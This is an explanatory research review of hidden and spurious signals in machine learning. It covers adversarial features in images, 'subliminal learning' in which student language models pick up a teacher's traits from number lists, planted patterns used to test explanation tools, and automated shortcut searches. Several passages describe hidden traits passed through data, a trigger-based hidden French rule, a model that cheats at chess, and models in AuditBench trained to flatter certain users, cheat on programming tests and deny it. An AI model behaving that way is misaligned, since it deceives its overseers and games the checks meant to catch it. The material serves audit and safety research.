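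They use the word "feature" for any number that a model could compute from a whole image, such as how furry it looks, rather than for a single input. The image is x, the feature is f(x), and the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call it useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

Now suppose an opponent may add a small change δ to each image, and always picks the change that hurts the feature most. The feature is robust if it stays useful:

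average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

As an invented example, suppose each image has 10,000 pixels whose brightness varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. In pictures of cats, a scattered half of the pixels is on average 0.02 brighter and the other half 0.02 darker. In pictures of dogs, the reverse is true. Each pixel's correlation with the label is only 0.02, far too weak for anyone to see. But a model that adds up the first half and subtracts the second gets about +200 for a cat and −200 for a dog, with a standard deviation of 100, so it classifies 98% of the pictures correctly. An opponent can reverse the classifications by shifting every pixel by 0.04 towards the other class, which turns a cat's +200 into −200. After scaling, the average of y × f falls from 0.89 to −0.89.

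To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

- They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat".
- They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat.
- They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
- They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

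In one version they chose the new class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs from two standard collections.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

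The last row has the lowest figures but is the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The network was right 43.7% of the time, whereas guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10% of the time. It must therefore have learned from the invisible alterations, and these must resemble something in ordinary photographs of cats.

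The researchers also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. We would expect this if different networks pick up the same invisible features.

### Replies to the photograph experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned how much of the result came from invisible features, suggesting that the alterations might carry faint traces of visible ones, such as a slightly more cat-like outline. When the new classes were random, Goh found that visible ("robust") features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker for the fixed rule, because there the visible features point strongly to the wrong class.

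In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and can't be used to teach a new network to classify. Some adversarial examples therefore result only from faults in one particular network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim that useful invisible features exist, not that every adversarial example depends on one.

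Their definition also has a loophole. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, helped to show that combining a useless, fragile feature with a useful, robust one might produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network trained only on such combinations would have failed on ordinary photographs, and theirs did not. This seems right, so the experiment is better evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

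It is less clear what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests their usefulness more strictly, by checking whether a model can learn a good general representation of images from the non-robust features alone. The original experiment tested one task, on photographs from the same source as the training pictures. It shows that these features are unintuitive and pass the usual test on held-out data, but not that they would keep working on photographs from elsewhere.

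### Lists of numbers from a model that names cats

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an odder result, which they called subliminal learning. They worked with language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The experiment has five steps:

- Give a model, the "teacher", a standing instruction (a system prompt) to love cats.
- Ask it to continue short lists of numbers, such as one that begins 796, 689, 494.
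- Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
- Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
- Ask the student to name its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

The student often names cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the one open model they used, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

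In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 lists from a teacher with the cat instruction. With the most favourable training method, the student named cats 87% of the time, compared with about 1% for the model before fine-tuning, a figure reported in the group's earlier post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*. Some students also put the animal into short stories that had no reason to contain one.

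These experiments need a control because fine-tuning can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the teacher's trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even number lists from a teacher with no preference could shift the probability of particular answers. Researchers therefore train a second student on data from a teacher without the trait.

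Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, did this with a more useful trait. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A control student, trained the same way on an ordinary model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6%.

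### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team also proved a theorem about students that start with the same weights as their teacher. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards naming cats, and call the change in its weights T. The student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's output on some other task, such as continuing lists. Call the change in the student's weights S. Then

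S · T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes for each weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction and become a little more likely to name cats. The theorem rules out a move in the opposite direction.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Both start at 0. The model's score for cats is 3a + b, and its output on the number task is a − b. The teacher's training step raises a by 0.3 and b by 0.1, so its cat score rises to 1.0 and its number output to 0.2. Training the student to match only the 0.2 raises its a by 0.1 and lowers its b by 0.1.

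The student's b has moved the wrong way, but S · T is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02, and its cat score has risen by 0.2. In this model S · T is always the squared gap between the two outputs multiplied by a positive step size, so it can't be negative. It could be negative for a student with different starting weights, because most of the gap between its output and the teacher's would come from the different start. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion by a separate derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

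The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and trained only on copying the teacher's three extra outputs for images of random noise.

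Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, the student copied the extra outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is good evidence that the slight alignment causes the effect, at least in a network this small.

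A shared starting point seems to help transfer between language models a great deal, though it does not seem strictly necessary. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when a different model, Nemotron, learned from the letter-counting teacher's answers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did.

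| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lower percentages are well above chance, but most of the increases are small. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that in the digit experiment, the students' inner layers could start from different random weights or even have a different design, as long as the output layers were compatible. The theorem therefore gives one sufficient condition for the effect, and other conditions may produce it too.

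### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the old weights alone and learns a small correction to each table of weights:

new weights = old weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A

A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. B has 4,000 rows and r columns, where r is the rank, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns. If r is 8, the computer has to learn only the 64,000 numbers in B and A. The constant α controls the size of the correction.

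Nief and colleagues tried a wide range of ranks, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists at a time. The effect was weak at low ranks, stronger in the middle and weak again at high ranks. Before fine-tuning, the model named wolves 9% of the time. After fine-tuning on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and there was no effect for dolphins. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer any of the preferences.

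They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, which by default identifies the model as Qwen. They replaced this prompt with one about ChatGPT or left it empty, both when training the student and when testing it. The table shows the highest share of answers naming wolves at any rank from 2 to 256.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
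|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

The preference was strongest when the two prompts matched and was mostly weak or absent otherwise. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and context.

Feng's group replied first in the post and then in their November paper. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. With the usual choice of α, low ranks need larger steps. When Feng's group tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the weak results at low ranks disappeared, and rank 1 transferred the preference best.

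High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data to transfer the preference. With 25,800 lists, full fine-tuning produced a student that named cats only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 lists it transferred the preference strongly. Training on the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not make up for having fewer lists. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

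So the claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artefact is wrong, although LoRA makes the effect appear with far less data. However, Feng's team reported each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) also observed the rise and fall with rank, and describes the combined influence of rank, layers, learning rate and data as an open question.

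The finding about prompts is better supported. Feng's team trained and tested their student models with the same default prompt, so their results don't contradict it. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) also report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppress the effect.

Limiting a model's freedom can make it pick up more of an unrelated preference. Feng and colleagues suggest this happens because a flexible model can memorise individual lists, while a more constrained one has to find a simple change that helps with all of them. Behaving as if it had been given the cat instruction may be such a change.

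Results in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers found that the instruction acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. When they cancelled this vector while the teacher was writing its lists, the lists lost nearly all their effect. A single vector probably doesn't explain every case, because Dubiński and colleagues could not find one that reproduced everything their letter-counting student had learned.

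### What a reader of the data could find

Someone who reads the lists sees only numbers, and a language model may do no better. Blank and colleagues used a language model to screen the 10,000 lists they released, and those lists still transmitted the preference for cats.

Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* why inspecting examples one at a time doesn't help. Each list may be only slightly more likely under the cat instruction than without it, but fine-tuning adds up these small differences. Suppose a model starts 50% of its lists with a number below 500, and the cat instruction raises this to 52%. In a sample of 50 lists, the difference is one list, while chance typically moves the count by three or four. In 10,000 lists, the difference is 200, while chance typically moves the count by about 50.

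In some models, counting the numbers can reveal a signal that people miss when they read the lists. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In the OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%, so more of the signal must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the later numbers or in the order of the numbers. Schrodi and colleagues trace the effect to the places where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently, which they put at about 5% to 18% of the text.

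Even with a perfect count, an inspector would need lists that the same model produced without the instruction to judge whether 52% is unusual. The inspector would also have no reason to connect numbers below 500 with cats.

Ordinary text can carry a hidden preference even when nobody wrote the text for that purpose. Some training sets consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer marked. Syla and Li describe a method that scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" strengthens a model's preference for the marked answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs makes a model favour owls, even after the researchers remove pairs directly related to owls. A reader would find nothing suspicious in any single pair, because the signal comes from which pairs the researchers kept.

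Reading the data does sometimes reveal the bias. In another version of the experiment, a teacher with a bias towards a target such as the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. A filter removes mentions of the target, and a language model given the target removes subtler hints. The student still picks up the bias, but Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often identify the target from the remaining answers. The number lists are an extreme case, and data that consist of sentences are still worth reading.

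However, inspecting the data alone cannot settle what a model will learn from it. The same 25,800 lists produced a student model that named cats 87% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 3% of the time with another. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone checking model-written data also consider how developers will use it.

Testing the finished student is more direct, but the tester has to know which prompts to try. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the students learned only from numbers it generated. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for other prompts, so a tester who used only men's names would have missed the behaviour.

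In another experiment, a teacher model that cheated at chess passed the habit to its students through lists of numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text as well as on its choices, so they had information that a reader of the lists would not see. The French rule also passed to students trained on the written lists alone, but more weakly and only with 4.5 million lists. Methods exist for removing unwanted traits during fine-tuning, but they too work best when someone knows which trait to look for.

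### How far the comparison with a risk score goes

The invisible features in photographs are much like the odd columns in a recidivism dataset. Both are regularities in the data themselves, help models predict new cases from the same source, and can be learned by different kinds of model.

In the invented probation file, the version of the intake form predicted rearrest only because it showed which office had checked the records. The number lists similarly carry traces of the model that wrote them and of its instructions. Held-out data don't reveal the problem in either case. Testing the student on new lists from the same teacher would show only that it imitates such lists well.

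Anyone with the probation file can calculate that the form number has a correlation of 0.2 with rearrest, because both are columns in the file, but the number lists have no column for cats. The connection between certain numbers and cats lies mainly in the weights of the model that generated the lists, which is why a student model with different weights picks up little or nothing of it. An ordinary regression fitted to the lists could learn which numbers are common, but nothing about animals.

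The two cases also differ in where the harm appears. The form number makes the risk scores wrong at a third office, so checking those scores against later arrests would reveal the problem. The student's number lists contain no errors, and the change appears only when someone asks it about something else.

A simple recidivism formula couldn't acquire a hidden trait this way. It has only one task, and fitting an ordinary regression normally gives the same weights whatever the starting values.

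## Planted patterns: a test of explanation tools

The researchers in the number-list experiments knew which preference to test for because they had planted it. Others have planted patterns to test explanation tools, which estimate what drove a trained model's output. These estimates are hard to check with ordinary data. If a heatmap of an X-ray highlights the lungs, the network may depend on the lungs, or the map may be wrong. But if researchers plant a pattern in the training images and confirm that the network depends on it, they know what a correct explanation would highlight.

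### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three patterns in training images: a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a vertical stripe, and a blurred background. They used 12,282 hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, 5,778 knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To make each contaminated training set, they added one pattern to the images of a single class. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

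Training on contaminated images doesn't guarantee that a network uses the pattern, so the team tested whether it did. They took pattern-free images that the network had put in other classes, added the pattern, and measured the fraction that moved to the linked class. If adding the tag moves 180 out of 200 such X-rays to the pre-puberty group, the network's score is 0.9. The team counted a network as relying on the pattern if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every pattern and class. They therefore tested the tools only on clear cases, while a real model might fall somewhere in between.

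### Three kinds of tool

Feature attribution produces heatmaps, such as the saliency maps of the COVID-19 X-rays, that score each pixel's contribution to an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, here the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter. The gradient can miss a pattern that has already had its full effect. Suppose a network's output is twice the brightness of the tag, up to a maximum of 1, and the tag has a brightness of 1. Making the tag slightly brighter changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, even though the tag produced the whole output. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients as the image brightens gradually from black, which credits the tag with the full output of 1. The team also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works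 backwards through the network.

Concept activation tests an idea that the user supplies. To test for the tag, the user collects some images with tags and some without, runs them through the network, and records its internal numbers. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction that stands for "tag". The tool calculates

sensitivity = gradient · tag direction

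where the gradient now lists how fast the output for a class rises with each internal number. With only two internal numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a tag direction of (0.8, 0.6) give 1.6 − 0.6, or 1, so more "tag" raises the output. Adebayo and colleagues used a version called TCAV. Besides the planted patterns, they tested the parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist.

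The third kind of tool ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For each training image, it estimates how much the error on one X-ray would change if that image had more weight in training. Retraining the network thousands of times would take too long, so the tool uses a mathematical approximation. The approximation can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team applied it to a simpler model that imitated the original.

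### What the tools revealed

The team measured three things:

- **Known signal:** when an image contains the pattern and the network relies on it, how closely does the explanation match an ideal one that points only to the pattern?
- **Cause for concern:** when an image lacks the pattern, how similar are the explanations from a network that relies on the pattern and from a normal one?
- **False alarm:** when an image contains the pattern but the network ignores it, does the explanation point to the pattern anyway?

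The researchers compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
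|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. For the dog photographs, the two cases hardly differed. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network uses the tag, and DeGrave's team was right to check its COVID-19 heatmaps by swapping the markers between X-rays. The heatmaps were much worse at finding the blur. For hands, their similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21.

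The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. On hand X-rays without a tag, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both kinds of network (0.75), so a user would have had little reason to worry. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the team's scale. But two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much, and the difference would help a user only if they could tell what it meant.

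Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripe when the team tested for them, but had difficulty detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When the team tested only for the parts of the hand, scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network.

The rankings worked if the user started with a tagged X-ray, because the most influential training images then tended to have tags too. However, people also judge such rankings by whether the top images belong to the same class as the X-ray. By that standard, the networks that relied on a planted pattern looked better than the normal ones, presumably because all the images with the pattern came from one class. This check could therefore make someone more confident in a faulty model.

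### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The team also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

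| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept activation scores rejected the faulty classifier, and only when the pattern was visible.

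Even among people who weren't warned, all three tools lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, and the team reports the effects as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the classifier. The ranked images also lowered the rating of the normal classifier, so they may just have made people more doubtful in general. Like the workers who saw a formula for apartment prices, these participants had relevant information and mostly failed to use it.

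### Why users have to know what to look for

A heatmap can highlight only what is in the picture. Suppose a hospital gives an engineer a network that detects knee arthritis using a hospital tag on the X-ray. If she tests it on X-rays without tags, she gets heatmaps of knees, which can't reveal that the network relies on tags. To find the problem, she needs to take a tagged X-ray and ask what raised the output for the class linked to the tag. If she uses concept activation instead, she has to think of collecting tagged images, and if she uses ranked training images, she has to start from a tagged X-ray.

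If one image in 200 has the pattern, someone who looks at 50 random heatmaps has only a 22% chance of seeing it at least once.

Early demonstrations of these tools looked more successful because the conditions were easier. In 2016, for example, researchers applied a tool called LIME to the model that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Anyone could see the snow in the pictures and understand why it was a problem. Adebayo and colleagues note that many of the reported successes involved patterns that the researchers already knew or suspected. These demonstrations are good evidence that the tools can confirm a suspected pattern, but they don't show that the tools can alert researchers to a pattern they didn't suspect.

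Models that use a table of named features have less of this problem. Every client in the invented probation file has an intake form number, so a feature attribution for any client can include it. An X-ray has no such field for a tag, so an attribution can't highlight the tag when it is missing from the image.

### Information that people cannot see

An explanation can look normal to a person and still contain information about the fault. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 networks that relied on a planted pattern and 100 that did not, all on pictures of simple shapes. The pattern was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. They then used 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. They tested the classifier on the other 30 of each, where guessing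 would be right 50% of the time.

The classifier was right for 98.7% to 100% of the heatmaps on one collection of shapes, depending on the pattern, and for 71.7% to 83.1% on the other. It also did better than chance with influential training images and with concepts. Most surprisingly, it still worked on heatmaps of images that had no planted pattern and belonged to classes unrelated to it. On the first collection, it was right for at least 98.4% of these heatmaps, although a person would see nothing odd in them.

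This contradicts the idea that explanations of clean images are uninformative, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on a particular pattern, whereas she has one network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise Adebayo's measures. In one of their tests, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and a heatmap of random noise scored 0.965. The two heatmaps also had nearly identical scores on the other two measures. This is a good reason to be cautious about Adebayo's similarity figures, but it doesn't affect the user study.

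### One to three examples can be enough

Adebayo's team added the pattern to a whole class of training images, but a network can learn a pattern from far fewer. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to as few as one image in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000. They counted a test image as affected if adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of the linked class by more than 10 percentage points. The strongest pattern was random noise across the whole picture. The share of affected test images rose significantly when only one to three training images contained it.

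This effect is much weaker than the one Adebayo's team required, since a 10-point rise often leaves the predicted class unchanged. But ordinary testing would hardly reveal it. On CIFAR-10, every network in the experiment scored between 87.6% and 89.3% on normal test images, including those trained with 1,000 contaminated examples. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall more noticeably at around 10 to 100 contaminated examples.

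Natural patterns can have the same effect. The researchers took photographs sorted by object and setting, and removed every training picture in one setting, such as autumn. They then put back ten pictures of one object in that setting, such as airplanes in autumn. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for the chosen one. They also describe an earlier face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier rated every picture with a pink background as more likely to be Blair.

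Someone who looks through a sample of the training images is very unlikely to find three out of 50,000. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the images during training both weakened the effect, but neither removed it completely.

### Newer tools for images

One solution is to look for the pattern in the training images, since the model learned it from them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine a ranking of training images with a heatmap. They treat two images as related if the small change in the weights that reduces the error on one would also reduce it on the other. They then calculate which pixels in each of the most influential training images make it influential.

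Researchers planted a patch in pictures used to train a network to recognise sheep and cows. An ordinary heatmap of a test picture without the patch can't show the patch, but the researchers' maps highlighted it in the training pictures. With these maps, the user doesn't need to start with an image that contains the pattern. Someone still has to look at the map and recognise the patch as a problem, and a blurred background would probably be harder to spot.

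*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for explanations that stand out from the rest. The researchers added artificial marks, such as a timestamp, to medical images from the "disease" class. They found a separate cluster of the network's internal concepts that responded to the mark. The user has to examine the unusual clusters and decide which ones matter, but doesn't have to name the mark in advance.

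Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also used to name themes in text, produce a long list of possible concepts without anyone suggesting them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used one on chest X-rays in which they had deliberately linked a misleading signal to the diagnosis. An automated procedure picked out the spurious concepts from the autoencoder's list. The researchers then trained the network with a penalty for relying on them:

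total error = prediction error + λ × average of (effect of the concept on the output)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy reached its maximum in the group of patients for whom the network did worst. This result is among the most encouraging so far because it covers both finding the signal and reducing its influence, though the researchers had made the signal unusually strong.

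### Sparse autoencoders on text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether an autoencoder can find a planted correlation in a collection of documents. The researchers hid ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. In one version, the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis. For every pair of concepts, they calculated

score = ln(p(both) ÷ (p(first) × p(second))) ÷ −ln p(both)

where p is the share of texts that contain the concept. The score is 0 for unrelated concepts and 1 for concepts that always occur together. If 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 have many emojis, and all the Croatian ones are among those 20, the score is ln(50) ÷ −ln(0.01), or 0.85. The researchers then discarded pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

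This method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. The test shows that the autoencoder can find a correlation in the data, but not that a model would use it.

Researchers also commonly test whether an autoencoder can help remove a spurious signal from a classifier. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this test using a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, for example, the professors are men and the nurses are women. The tester uses a second model, trained to recognise gender, to choose which autoencoder concepts to delete. Because the tester already knows which signal to remove, a good result is little evidence that an autoencoder can help find an unknown one.

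Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders looked promising for spotting spurious correlations in text datasets, but that simpler methods could achieve similar results. Lee and colleagues also warn that concepts found in one kind of data may not carry over to another. They cite a study in which an internal feature linked to refusing requests, identified using chat conversations, did not work the same way on ordinary web text.

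### Planted behaviours in language models

The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), planted behaviours in language models instead of marks in images. It trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about what was wrong. Like the people in Adebayo's study who weren't warned, the investigator didn't know what to look for.

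With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many different openings for the tested model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

Autoencoders did help in one case, a version of the model that opposed AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without an autoencoder and 8 of 16 with one, because the autoencoder's list included concepts related to AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder listed a concept about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never worked out the behaviour.

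Tools that generate varied prompts may work well because they produce the situations in which a behaviour appears. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

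The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so faults that develop naturally may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

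## Automated searches for patterns nobody listed in advance

Most explanation tools can confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects, but they rarely reveal one that nobody suspected. In 2026 several research groups tried to build software that finds possible shortcuts itself. The most thorough attempt is *UNMASK*, which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava published in August. It searches for possible shortcuts in a model that classifies text, then tests whether the model uses them.

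### From 625 proposals to ten patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava worked mainly with classifiers that compare two sentences. Taking the first sentence as true, the classifier decides whether the second follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence pairs came from MNLI, a standard collection, and the classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models. The researchers chose these models because an earlier study had established which shortcuts each one uses, so they could check their results against those shortcuts.

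The search has five steps:

- GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes up to five surface patterns per batch and writes a one-line program for each that returns true or false for any pair.
- A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the programs match their descriptions, and the software merges near-duplicates.
- The software runs every program on all 5,000 pairs. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern is associated with one of the three answers in 70% of the pairs and again in the other 30%.
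- The researchers look at pairs where the pattern points to the wrong answer, and check whether the classifier gives that answer unusually often.
- GPT-4o edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the linked answer falls.

GPT-4o made 625 proposals, which yielded 172 distinct, working programs. The researchers chose to keep the ten that scored best in the third step, so ten is not a count of the shortcuts in the data. BERT used nine of the ten, and RoBERTa used six.

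The third step measures association with an odds ratio. In the invented probation file, 250 of North's 500 clients have a rearrest on record, so their odds are 250 to 250, or 1. South's odds are 150 to 350, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.43, or 2.3. A ratio of 1 means no association, and the search requires at least 1.5. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Linked answer | Odds ratio | Average drop after editing (BERT) | Models shown to use it |
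|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation, such as "never" | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT |
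| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

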